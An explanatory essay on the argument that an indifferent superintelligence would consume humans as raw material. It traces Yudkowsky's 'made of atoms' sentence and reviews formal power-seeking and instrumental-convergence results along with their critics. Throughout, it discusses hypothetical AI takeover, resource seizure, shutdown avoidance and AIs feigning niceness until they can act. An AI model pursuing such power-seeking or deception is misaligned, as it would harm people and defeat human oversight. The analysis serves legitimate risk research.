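# Humans as raw material for an indifferent superintelligence

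## The argument and the evidence that bears on it

One argument that advanced AI could cause human extinction is that a superintelligent AI would use humans as raw material. On this argument, an AI far more capable than humanity, pursuing goals unrelated to people, would destroy or displace them because it could find other uses for their bodies and for the land, food and sunlight that keep them alive. The AI would not need to hate people to do this. *The Problem*, a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that calls for a halt to the development of such AI, compares humanity's position to that of crabgrass on a construction site.

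In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the two theses on which the argument rests and added in a footnote that human beings might be threats to a superintelligent AI but "certainly constitute physical resources". The idea is best known from a slogan that people consist of atoms an AI could use for something else. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI write in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), that the most likely outcome of a rush to smarter-than-human AI is that the AI consumes the Earth for resources and wipes out humanity in the process. Broader versions of the argument circulate widely. In *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of public disagreement about AI risk, 14 chains of reasoning from 12 speakers end with a misaligned superintelligence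 eliminating humanity.

### The steps

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Someone builds a superintelligence whose goals give people no weight.
2. More matter and energy would serve those goals.
3. The superintelligence has the power to take what people hold.
4. Taking it yields more than it costs.
5. So people lose their bodies, land, food or sunlight.

Speakers often leave out step 4. The typical argument in *Why They Disagree* goes from goals at odds with human welfare, to acquiring resources, to displacing humanity, without comparing what the AI would gain with what it would spend. The abundance argument is an obvious objection to this step. It holds that an AI might leave the Earth alone because space contains far more matter and energy. Defenders reply that an agent takes whatever is worth the effort, however much is available elsewhere. How strong a reason such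 an AI would have to take the Earth's resources depends largely on which side is right.

Step 3 is an assumption made for the sake of argument, and it is far from settled. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, objects that intelligence is not the same as power. Tighter security at AI companies and biology laboratories could hinder the AI, and so could cheap models that monitor its messages, or billions of other capable AI agents that don't want one of them to take over. MIRI answers that a superintelligence would be at least the equal of a small nation of brilliant scientists thinking ten thousand times faster than people, which comes to about two hundred years of thought every week. But the value of a lake or a wheat field to an AI does not depend on whether people could defend it, so we can study an AI's incentive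 to take resources without first deciding who would win.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, went through six premises, from the feasibility of powerful planning systems to the permanent disempowerment of humanity. He estimated the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and raised that estimate to more than 10% the following year. Disempowered people might still live, as chimpanzees do in a world that humans run. In the raw-material argument they would not, because the AI would have a better use for something they need or are made of. The argument that an AI might kill people to remove a threat, for instance to stop them from building a rival superintelligence, is a separate one.

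### Terms

*Superintelligence* here means an AI far more capable than humanity at science, engineering and strategy. MIRI similarly defines it as an AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. In chess, a program on an ordinary laptop reliably beats the best human player, who can predict that the program will win but not which moves it will use. A superintelligence would have that kind of advantage in every field at once. Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim that any existing system comes near this.

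*Misalignment* means that an AI pursues goals its makers did not intend. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) describes a simple software agent whose designers rewarded it for keeping the number of visibly dry tomatoes low. It learned to put a bucket over its head so that it saw no dry tomatoes, and it stopped watering them. Misalignment can also be trivial. Thorstad points out that an AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it would not kill anyone.

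Step 1 therefore needs something much stronger than misalignment. It needs an *indifferent optimizer*, an agent that pushes hard toward its goal and gives human welfare no weight, for or against. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, accepts that everyone would die if AIs with effectively all power had no motive to keep people alive. But in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he puts the chance that they would have at least a small motive at perhaps 85%, either because they cared slightly themselves or because another party, such as an alien civilisation, would compensate them for sparing people. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, and one commenter put the chance at no more than 10 to 15%.

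*Orthogonality* is the thesis that high intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom, who named the thesis, imagined an AI whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and another that calculates the digits of pi forever. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, so such an AI might or might not be wise or fully rational. The thesis is about which minds are possible, not how likely real training is to produce any particular goal. Bostrom also says it doesn't imply that giving a superintelligence a particular goal would be easy.

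*Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as energy and matter. *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?*, another page of Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, uses the example of mining. People have no inborn interest in what lies a hundred metres underground, yet they dig enormous pits because metal helps them get so many of the things they do want. An AI that cared only about software would still need chips, electricity and cooling. Bostrom's list of uses for extra resources includes faster computation, backup copies and defences, which together could absorb far more than one planet.

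Thorstad distinguishes three claims that go by this name: that power and resources would be useful for many goals, that many agents would in fact pursue them, and that they would do so to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law. In his view, the leading arguments establish the first claim and assume the other two. His objection does little to weaken step 2, which claims only usefulness. It bears on step 1, because an agent with his scruples gives people weight, and an indifferent optimizer by definition has no such scruples. An aligned AI would also give people weight, though it might need just as much electricity as the sand-counter. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that an AI that robustly pursued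 the goal of saving humans from harm would not drive them extinct, because that would harm them.

A *joule* is an amount of energy, roughly what it takes to lift an apple by a metre. A *watt* is a rate of energy use, one joule per second. A human body at rest uses about 100 watts, as much as an old-fashioned light bulb, and the brain accounts for about 20 of those. Over a day, the body uses 8.6 million joules, or a little over 2,000 kilocalories of food. The world uses about 20 terawatts (20 trillion watts), including the energy lost in engines and power stations. Divided among 8.3 billion people, that is about 2,400 watts each, or 24 times what a resting body needs.

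### Three versions

Writers who say that an AI would "use" humanity may mean any of three things. MIRI lists air, sunlight, water, food and the human body in a single sentence as resources that an AI could repurpose. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) more carefully separates the case in which humans consist of useful resources from the case in which they only use resources that the AI also seeks.

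**Bodies as material.** On the literal reading, the AI collects people for their chemical energy or their atoms. Bostrom's footnote suggests this reading. For step 4 to hold here, a body must yield more resources than the AI uses to find, seize and process it. Both amounts can, at least in principle, be estimated.

**Habitat taken for other uses.** In this scenario, people die because the AI covers farmland with solar panels, drains the rivers for cooling, shades the Sun or heats the planet, not because it wants their bodies. In MIRI's version, self-replicating machinery that grows exponentially could make the Earth uninhabitable within a few months through waste products and heat. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) starts from the physics of that heat. All the energy a computer draws ends up as heat in its surroundings, so more computing means more waste heat, whatever the computing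 is for. Greenblatt also thinks that industrial expansion would kill people by default, perhaps by boiling the oceans or dismantling the biosphere (all living things on Earth and the places they live in). He guesses that if misaligned AIs take over, there is a 15% chance that expansion causes literal extinction and a 25% chance that it kills a large fraction of humanity, which includes the 15%.

Levin objects to this picture in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. He argues that people would fight back, so they are unlikely to die passively and by accident while factories spread around them. He expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction. This objection is about step 3, and if the AI has the power assumed in that step, resistance changes how people die more than whether they lose the land.

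The habitat version is also confused with a claim about materials. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes how AI systems in need of more computing power might cover the Earth with data centres and level the cities, which are also rich stores of building material. Both ideas concern things people own and live among, such as steel, concrete and land. A city could be worth dismantling even if its inhabitants' bodies had no value as material.

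**People outbid in markets.** *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes an economy in which AI systems compete with people for land, energy and raw materials. Total output rises, but so do the prices of these scarce inputs, until people struggle to afford even necessities. If AI systems also use the inputs more efficiently, owners have a reason to divert those inputs from human uses. Producers might then stop making the goods people need, since people would have an ever smaller share of the money. People would lose access to resources through rising prices rather than through force, as in step 3. This process could begin with systems well short of superintelligence, while the law protects everyone's property.

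Evidence against one version of the argument can leave the others unaffected. If human bodies turned out to be poor fuel, the first version would be weaker, but an AI that wanted the sunlight falling on wheat fields would be no less dangerous to the people who eat the wheat. Likewise, high electricity prices near data centres today may tell us something about markets without showing whether anyone would find it worthwhile to dismantle a person.

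### Which step each kind of evidence can test

No one has observed a superintelligence, and most of the evidence is indirect. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence on misaligned power-seeking in 2023 and found it hard to be extremely confident either that such power-seeking poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) still cites her conclusion. But researchers can check some steps in the argument more fully than others.

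| Kind of evidence | Step | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | None directly | What proponents have claimed, and in which words | Whether the claim is true |
| Theory | 1, 2 and 4 | Whether indifference and usefulness together imply taking | Whether real AI systems fit the assumptions |
| Tests of AI systems, and incidents | 1 and 2 | Whether present systems disregard people or gather resources unasked | How a system with a real chance of taking over would act |
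| Measurements of the Earth | 4 (yield) | How much matter and energy people and other life hold | What it would cost to collect |
| Physics | 2 and 4 (yield) | The most computation that a kilogram or a joule could buy | How near to that limit any engineer could come |
| Engineering models | 4 (cost) | The time and energy it would take to dismantle a planet | Whether anyone could build the machines |
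| Growth estimates | 4 (yield) | The time an AI would gain by using the Earth's ready resources first | How much it would value an earlier start |
| Cost comparisons | 4 (cost) | Whether the Earth or space supplies energy and matter more cheaply | Costs after a superintelligence has redesigned the industry |
| Economic models | 4 and 5, market version | The conditions under which wages no longer buy food, shelter and energy | Whether those conditions will arise |
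| Market data | 5, market version | Whether demand from AI already raises the price of power, land and chips | What happens once AI systems do the buying for themselves |

Most of the numerical estimates concern step 4, because people can at least try to estimate yield and cost. Step 1 is harder to estimate. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he calls far from the best, to suppose that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. He then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. The model refused on moral grounds. He takes this as a sign that advanced systems need not receive their goals in the crude form that older thought experiments assume. He also argues that no known case of an AI learning the wrong goal comes close to the indifference the argument requires. MIRI would not accept the test, because an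 AI can give the answers its developers hope for on an ethics question without having the values behind them, and a system with no real option of taking over is in a different situation from one that has it. MIRI notes that even fairly unintelligent humans manage to act nice until they see an opening.

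## The documentary record of the "made of atoms" sentence

"The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you ..." (Yudkowsky, 2006). The sentence comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, the draft of which he dated 31 August 2006. Oxford University Press published the chapter in 2008 in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković.

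People usually quote the slogan on its own. In the chapter, it appears in the ninth section, after a long argument about why people misjudge minds unlike their own. The lines just before it contain a condition that the slogan leaves out.

### The sentence in its chapter

Yudkowsky opened by warning that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. He put much of the blame on anthropomorphism, the habit of expecting human traits in things that aren't human. Old pulp magazine covers sometimes showed a bug-eyed alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress, as if a creature with a completely different evolutionary history would find her attractive. He also described a 1996 experiment by Barrett and Keil, whose subjects said they believed God could be in many places and attend to many events at once. When they retold stories in which God saves someone from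 drowning, however, they described God as being in one place and doing one thing after another. Another group, who heard the stories with a superintelligent computer called Uncomp in God's place, made the same mistake to a lesser degree. So people who sincerely believe that an AI would be unlike a person may still picture a person when they reason about it.

Yudkowsky wrote that two AI designs might have less in common with each other than a human has with a petunia, so he advised against predicting what "AIs" in general will want. His example of a powerful process without a humanlike mind was natural selection. It isn't friendly, he wrote, "nor does it hate you, nor will it leave you alone". This passage is close to the sentence about atoms in its wording and in the idea that something with no feelings about people can still kill them. Many biologists before the 1960s expected natural selection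 to produce results that people would find nice, and they thought up elaborate reasons why it would. They were disappointed, because natural selection doesn't start from a pleasant result and look for ways to reach it.

In the same part of the chapter, Yudkowsky described an error he called the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy. A superintelligence could make a cheesecake the size of a city, but it doesn't follow that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes, because the AI would also have to want them. One of his examples was the claim that an AI could wipe out humanity and therefore would. Out of context, his own sentence about atoms looks like another example, because it mentions only what the AI can do with them, while the lines before it give the motive.

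Those lines come from a scenario in which Yudkowsky imagined a mind that runs a million times as fast as a human brain, and so does a year of thinking in 31 seconds. Such a mind would want machinery that keeps up with it. His candidate was molecular nanotechnology, tiny machines that build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. He sketched a way the AI might acquire this technology in about a week, and admitted that the route was only something he had thought of. He wrote that one attraction of the technology is that atoms provide a ready supply of precise parts, which is probably why the sentence is about atoms rather than flesh or energy.

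An "unFriendly" AI, one whose makers had failed to make it benevolent, could then rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goal. Yudkowsky wrote that this would be fatal if the AI did not specifically take into account the effect on living things and people. The sentence about atoms comes next. In the following paragraph he imagined a benevolent AI with the same technology, which he thought might make living cells programmable and so cure cancer, diabetes and obesity along the way.

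Yudkowsky was already making both a literal claim and a point about motives in 2006. He meant that such an AI would take human bodies apart, but as a small part of taking everything apart. He did not compare the value of a body's atoms with the effort of collecting them, and he had little reason to, because the AI he described would have self-copying machines that could already process whole planets.

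### Earlier forms

Yudkowsky was circulating a version of the chapter at least twelve weeks before the date on the August draft. In an email to several mailing lists on 6 June 2006, he defended it against Bill Hibbard, an AI researcher whose work it criticised. Hibbard had proposed in 2001 that designers give intelligent machines an inborn love of humans by first training them to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky objected that a superintelligence with this goal might fill the galaxy with molecule-sized smiley faces, if these counted as smiles under the rule it had learned.

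Hibbard replied that a system better than any human at recognising expressions would not be fooled by tiny smiley faces. Yudkowsky objected to the idea of the AI being fooled. He argued that the AI is its code, so it does not check that code against what the programmers meant. Making smiley faces looks like an error only to someone who already has the programmers' intention in mind. The smiley faces are one example of the "something else" for which an AI might use people's atoms. The dispute also shows that critics were questioning how alien an AI's goals would be before the slogan had spread.

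No earlier use of the sentence is known. The June draft may already have contained it. Yudkowsky may also have said it earlier in conversation or on a mailing list, where, he told Hibbard, people had proposed many of the ideas the chapter criticises.

The underlying idea is older. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky wrote that a future AI might be "benevolent or malevolent, safe or uncaring, helpful or hostile". By contrasting "uncaring" with "safe", he was already treating indifference as a danger separate from hostility. Writers on AI risk also credit the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky with a story about a program that tries to prove the Riemann hypothesis and takes over the Earth's resources to build more powerful computers. In 2003 Bostrom described a superintelligence with the goal of making paperclips that turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.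 In both stories, the machine harms people by taking over the planet they live on, whereas Yudkowsky's sentence is about the reader's own body, which may be one reason it is easier to remember.

### From chapter to slogan

Yudkowsky's website carried the draft of the chapter under a licence that let anyone copy it, provided they credited him and left the text unaltered. MIRI's website has a Korean translation of his August draft, including the passage on natural selection. But for some years the sentence about atoms was not an obvious choice for a summary of his views. In a copy of Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence* from September 2014 or later, the editors listed the chapter as further reading and described it as an account of what a friendly AI is and of two kinds of mistake that could produce an unfriendly one by accident, but they did not quote the sentence.

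Yudkowsky reworked the sentence in March 2016, in an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan on the blog EconLog. He listed four claims and asked which of them Caplan denied. In brief, they were:

1. Orthogonality is true, and AIs are not automatically nice.
2. Instrumental convergence means that an AI does not need to hate people to hurt them.
3. AIs may gain abilities very quickly, or come to differ enormously in ability, or both.
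4. Unfriendly AI is therefore a critical problem.

Under the second claim, the "something else" became paperclips. A paperclip maximiser, an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible, does not hate you but could make paperclips from your atoms, so leaving you alive "represents an opportunity cost and a number of foregone paperclips". In the 2006 chapter, people died because the AI was rearranging everything, whereas here the AI has a reason to take each particular person apart, since leaving that person alive means fewer paperclips. This brings the sentence much closer to step 4 of the argument, though Yudkowsky counted only the paperclips the AI would give up by leaving people alone, not the resources it would need to take them.

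Caplan's whole answer to the second claim was "Agree", but that did not mean he expected AI to use people as raw material. He thought it implausible that AIs would gain abilities very quickly, and he rejected Yudkowsky's conclusion. That conclusion, he wrote, required the claim that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice. He thought "not automatically nice" was a flimsy reason to worry, since no creature, group or species is automatically nice. He found the stronger claim plausible, but only because many governments would build un-nice AIs on purpose, and that scared him no more than the un-nice governments that already exist.

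A reader called John pointed out a tension in this position. If a paperclip maximiser would kill people for their atoms, it would be easy to make a dangerous AI by accident, without a malevolent government. In the comments, Yudkowsky asked Caplan whether he disagreed because he thought that a paperclip maximiser wouldn't be dangerous even if it were smarter than people, that it would never become much smarter, or that nobody except a government was likely to make one. Caplan seems, from his post, to have accepted what a powerful paperclip maximiser would do but doubted that one would exist.

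The journalist Tom Chivers gave the phrase a wider audience in 2019, when he called his book about Yudkowsky and the community around him *The AI Does Not Hate You*. The title omits the parts about love and atoms, so someone who had never heard of the argument could read the title as reassurance.

### The move to bodies, and away from them

By 2023, defenders were using the sentence to answer the more specific question of whether a truly indifferent AI might let people live because it had no particular reason to go out of its way to kill them. In the post *But why would the AI kill us*, Soares quoted Yudkowsky's sentence, with "made of atoms" in place of "made out of atoms", and immediately pointed to the large amount of energy in the biosphere. He added that animals eat plants and other animals for the same reason. He said that none of his points were new.

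The comparison with eating turns the claim into a prediction that people can check with measurements, which the original sentence was not. In the 2006 chapter, the atoms were parts for machines, and the argument did not require a human body to be a better source of them than a rock. If the AI wants living things as fuel, the claim depends heavily on how much energy they hold.

Yudkowsky's own answers were moving away from atoms and towards energy and time. In the *Transcript* of a question session that followed his appearance on the podcast *Bankless*, someone asked why an AI had to take people's atoms and reassemble them when it could fly off to somewhere more interesting. Yudkowsky said that it could leave people alone if it wanted to, but that otherwise it could colonise the universe slightly earlier by first consuming the readily accessible energy on the Earth's surface. He also agreed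 that the AI would need to care about people only a very tiny amount to spare them. He took little comfort in this, because he thought getting an AI to care a tiny amount was basically the same problem as getting it to care completely.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky defended the conclusion mainly in terms of sunlight and land. He argued that trade isn't always more profitable than taking what the other side has. His example was the horse, which can end up at the glue factory because feeding it isn't always profitable. The factory uses the horse's body, but the horse dies because its food costs more than its work is worth. A person who loses the sunlight that grows their food is in a similar position.

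The slogan stayed the same when its defence changed. People who know it still picture an AI collecting bodies, while Yudkowsky's more recent arguments are largely about an AI that takes the things bodies depend on. *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, Gareth Watkins's hostile *New Statesman* review (2025) of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the book's central story, in which an AI named Sable reduces the human population with a series of engineered pandemics. That is an attack on people, which is different from using them as raw material. A point in the *Book Review* of the same book on the blog Astral Codex Ten applies well to the slogan. The reviewer writes that even people who think they know the case for AI risk have probably heard only a few stray sentences, much as everyone "knows" the *Odyssey* but hardly anyone has read a line of it.

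### What critics object to

Some critics dispute the claim about motives. The Wikipedia article cites philosophers who hold that any truly rational agent would naturally be benevolent. Its sources include András Kornai, who argued in 2014 that the logic of advanced AI systems would compel them to behave morally. If this were true, there could be no superintelligence that neither hates nor loves people, and orthogonality would be false. Brian, a reader of the Caplan exchange, similarly wrote that perfectly rational AIs would act exactly as people do when they behave rationally in the same circumstances. But this assumes that the AIs want what people want, the assumption Yudkowsky had set out to challenge in 2006.

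Watkins accuses Yudkowsky of anthropomorphism. However inhuman Yudkowsky tries to make his AI, Watkins writes, it still wants to go on existing and to get as much as possible of whatever it values. He traces this to Yudkowsky's fear of death, which he connects with the death of Yudkowsky's brother in 2004. The charge is fair to raise against a writer who began with bug-eyed monsters. But in Yudkowsky's argument the AI has a reason to keep existing that doesn't depend on fear, because an AI that has been switched off makes no more paperclips. And an author's reasons for fearing something are poor evidence about whether it will happen. Watkins himself says that he can't tell whether AI will one day kill everyone. A favourable *Book Review* on the forum LessWrong, by contrast, accepts the claim in the book's title as probably true.

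Other critics doubt that an AI would use human bodies for their atoms. In the comments on Caplan's post, Brian suggested that an AI would get more atoms and energy by harvesting dark matter than by taking people apart. Another commenter, mjgeddes, thought that killing humans was an inefficient way to get resources and that an indifferent AI might just as plausibly ignore them and move into space. He quoted the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who expected very intelligent AIs to be interested mostly in each other, as goats are in other goats. Schmidhuber added that people are much smarter than ants but exterminate only the few that get into their homes.

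These are early versions of the abundance argument, and they don't depend on AIs being kind. Schmidhuber's version is weaker, because he predicts what AIs will find interesting from what goats and people find interesting. Mark Bahner, another reader, asked how anyone could have any idea about that, and added that ants survive partly because they provide useful ecological services. The point about resources is harder to dismiss, because it bears directly on step 4.

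## The theoretical case that indifference is enough

Without predictions about what AIs would find interesting, the abundance argument is a claim about gains and losses, so simple algebra shows what must be true for it to work.

### The marginal test

Suppose that an AI controls an amount R of matter and energy, and that people hold a further amount r. Taking it would cost the AI an amount c in the same units, which covers everything the AI spends on seizing, moving and processing what people hold. Let V(R) stand for how well the AI can achieve its goal with an amount R. If human welfare plays no part in the goal, the AI does better by taking whenever

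V(R + r − c) > V(R).

If more resources always help, even slightly, this is true exactly when r is greater than c, regardless of the AI's existing wealth, R. An AI with a thousand planets should still take one more if the planet yields more than taking it uses up. Diminishing returns do not change this, because even if the thousandth planet adds far less to the goal than the first did, it still adds something, and an indifferent optimizer has nothing to weigh against that gain. Under this rule, the *marginal test*, an agent takes a resource when it yields more than taking it uses up, however much is available elsewhere.

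The wealth in the rest of the universe matters when taking one resource delays taking another. Suppose that the AI has a fixed number of machines, which can work either on the Earth or at a much richer site in space. If it sends them to the Earth first, it reaches the richer site later and loses an amount d. The test becomes r − c > d, and d grows with the wealth of the other site. The AI might therefore pass over the Earth at first. But it could come back afterwards, and machines that build copies of themselves do not stay scarce for long. If the Earth's resources would help the AI reach space sooner, d is negative, and the wealth in space becomes a reason to take the Earth first.

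Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) built a mathematical model of this reasoning in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, partly to answer the physicist Frank Tipler's abundance argument. Their universe consists of separate regions, one of which contains people. At each step the agent divides its resources among the regions and acts in each one. Some actions use up resources and others produce them. The agent scores the final state of every region and adds up the scores. It is indifferent to the human region if every possible state of that region gets the same score.

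Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan a "cheap lunch" if it eventually returns at least the resources it uses, as when solar panels produce more energy than went into building them. They prove that if a cheap lunch in the human region would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without that region's resources, every optimal strategy takes something from the human region. The plan must run on resources that the agent's other projects leave idle, which is how their model allows for delay.

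The theorem only rules out an agent that leaves the Earth completely alone. An agent that put one solar panel in an empty desert would satisfy it without threatening anyone. To show how much an agent might take, Benson-Tilsen and Soares use a toy example, the Bit Universe, in which each region is a string of 0s and 1s. The agent can burn a digit, which yields one unit of energy and permanently scrambles that digit, or use one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If it is indifferent to the human region, and there are enough 0s elsewhere for it to work on, it burns every digit in the human region except perhaps one. If it does care about the human region, it fills the region with 1s and burns what is left over, whatever the people there would have preferred.

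People might also be worth more to an AI as trading partners than as raw material. In the model, the agent trades as long as trade gains it more than force would. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think it is reasonable to expect this of a machine not much more powerful than all of humanity. A much stronger one could rearrange the human region as it liked, so it would keep trading only if that gained it more than any other use of the land.

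### A small weight on human survival

Now let the AI value human survival by an amount w, measured on the same scale as V. If taking what people hold would kill them all, the AI takes it only when

V(R + r − c) − V(R) > w.

An AI with w at zero has no reason to spare people, however many resources it has. If w is above zero, the AI's wealth can matter. Suppose that V is the logarithm of R, so that each doubling of resources is worth the same, and that taking what people hold would bring a net gain of one unit. V would rise by about 0.001 for an AI with 1,000 units and by about 0.000000001 for an AI with a billion. If w is 0.000001, the poorer AI kills everyone and the richer one spares them. If V instead rises linearly with R, an extra unit is worth the same to both, and the richer AI takes it too unless w grows along with its wealth.

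Yudkowsky makes much the same point in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. He argues that if an AI cared about people at all, the Solar System wouldn't need to be large for it to spare them. Eight billion people at 100 watts each need 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth.

In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano drew a more hopeful conclusion from how few resources an AI would need to spare humans. He guessed that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion, so even a tiny preference about people would outweigh the gain. Human societies, he wrote, would spend more than a trillionth of their resources, about $100 a year for all of humanity, on many things they hardly care about, including respect for gods they are fairly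 sure don't exist. He also thought preferences form too messily for anyone to be confident that an AI would not care about people even a little. But w can also be negative. Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50%. He thought that wars between AIs, killings by weak AIs during a takeover, and AIs with preferences that conflict with human survival were all more likely causes than pure indifference.

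Soares answered that his post was only about what a completely indifferent AI would do, and that whether an AI would care is a separate argument. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans. He did not expect this to save anyone, because the AI might satisfy that concern with something it liked better than actual people. He compared this to humans who set out to preserve nature but might end up changing it deeply, for instance to stop wild animals from suffering. So a minute w may be enough if it attaches to living people as they are, but even a large w may not help if it attaches to something that only resembles them.

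Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove a version of the same result for their regions. The agent still takes something if its gain elsewhere exceeds the most that the state of the human region could matter to it. In *Philosophy of AI*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne discuss the possibility that w is large enough. They note that a power-seeking state doesn't necessarily obliterate all its competitors, since it may give at least modest weight to the welfare of people in other countries.

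### Why more resources should help

In step 2 of the argument, the derivation assumed that V always rises with R. This idea goes back to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that most highly capable AI systems would have "basic drives" to preserve themselves, keep their goals and acquire resources. In 2012 Bostrom developed this into the thesis of instrumental convergence, arguing that many intelligent agents would probably pursue such means because they are useful.

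The best-known attempt to prove something like this is *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021) by Alexander Turner and colleagues, whose argument Thorstad reconstructs. An agent moves among a finite number of states, each of which gives it a reward. It values a reward less the longer it has to wait, by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

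Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [best(s) − reward(s)].

Here best(s) is the discounted total reward from the best path starting at s, and the average is over all the rewards the agent might have. Subtracting the reward for s leaves only what the agent can still influence. The fraction in front keeps the total finite as γ approaches 1.

In one example, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right or shut itself down permanently. It can't leave either room once inside, but it can move around there, whereas shutdown has only one possible future. An agent that values being shut down at 3 and everything in the rooms at 2 or less will shut down. If we swap the 3 with the value of a place in one of the rooms, it will enter that room instead. Because the rooms contain several places, most ways of assigning the same values favour staying on.

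Turner and colleagues prove the general version. If the futures an agent can reach from one state include a copy of those it can reach from another, the first state gives it at least as much power under most ways of shuffling the rewards, and agents tend to do best by keeping their options open. They prove nothing about taking things from people, and only conjecture that agents who discount the future very little will tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

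Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, drops the assumption that the agent collects rewards as it goes. His agent chooses a path through a tree of decisions and chance events and cares only about the final outcome. He draws its goals at random, favouring no outcome in advance. At any point in the tree, the agent can bring about some range of probabilities for the outcomes. If one path widens this range in every direction, the agent can do better on that path whatever it wants, and is almost certain to choose it. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power come close to having this effect, though he admits that this involves quite a bit of idealisation.

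But most real choices make some outcomes possible and rule out others, and Tarsney proves that no ranking of every situation by power can predict what an agent with unknown goals will choose. An agent that finds nearly every outcome excellent wants protection from the few bad ones, while an agent that finds nearly every outcome worthless wants a better chance of the few good ones. He thinks this limit matters less for an AI with a good chance of near-absolute power, which most agents would find tempting. It could matter a great deal among many evenly matched AIs, where seeking power is risky.

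### The objections

Thorstad mainly objects that Turner and colleagues show why an agent might avoid being shut down, but the argument needs an agent that would disempower humanity. He also adds "Dreamland" to their example, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it might do nothing but count sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most agents will tend to go there. So either developers could make AIs safe by telling them about Dreamland, or counting options is a poor guide to what agents do. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for the view that a sophisticated agent would not be fooled by Dreamland, but then counting options is also a poor guide to whether agents would avoid shutdown.

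He also doubts that we can learn much about real agents by shuffling their values. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping those two values would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one, because his upbringing did not choose his values at random. Training does not choose an AI's values at random either. This is a good objection to deriving an AI's goals from a count of possible goals, but it doesn't affect the marginal test, which starts from an agent that already has w at zero.

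In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and assumes, for the sake of argument, that her desires are random and that we know nothing about them. He proves that in any one-off decision, Sia is just as likely to prefer one act to another as the reverse. With three options, she has at least a 25% chance of choosing each. She is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve her desires and acts that give her more choices later. Gallow finds no similar bias towards survival, better technology or more resources.

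This is consistent with the marginal test because Sia is not an indifferent optimizer. Gallow lets her have desires about every detail of how the world might go, including which act she performs. If she is calculating the digits of pi, she might dislike interrupting the work to take people apart, or she might enjoy it. In effect, her w is as likely to be positive as negative and may be as large as the weight on anything else she cares about. The theorem gives no reason to think that an agent whose w is zero would hold back. But it does show that we can't infer that w is zero merely from our ignorance of an AI's desires, as some versions of the argument seem to do.

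One reply is that real goals would be much simpler than Sia's. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an online encyclopedia entry, defines convergence in terms of "most compactly describable goals". A description of the goal of making paperclips need not mention people, which leaves w at zero. But none of these theorems addresses whether training produces compact goals.

A reader on LessWrong objected that Gallow's models contain no action like acquiring resources. Gallow replied that he was trying to prove things about every model, not a particular one, and that he had extended his results to sequences of decisions. That generality limits how far the results apply to the raw-material argument, which concerns the particular decisions where one option leaves the agent with more energy than it started with.

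Other philosophers question the idea of instrumental reasons itself. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2024), argues that anyone who claims that resources promote most goals first needs an account of what it is to promote a goal. In his view, accounts based on probability and on fit don't support the claim. The marginal test skips this problem by assuming that V exists, meaning that we can put a number on how well an AI is achieving its goal. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute a different item on Omohundro's list, goal preservation. They argue that rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals, because abandoning a goal is not a failure to take the means to a goal one has. Even if they are right, an AI that will later change its goal can still take a wheat field to pursue its current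 one.

### Goals that might leave people alone

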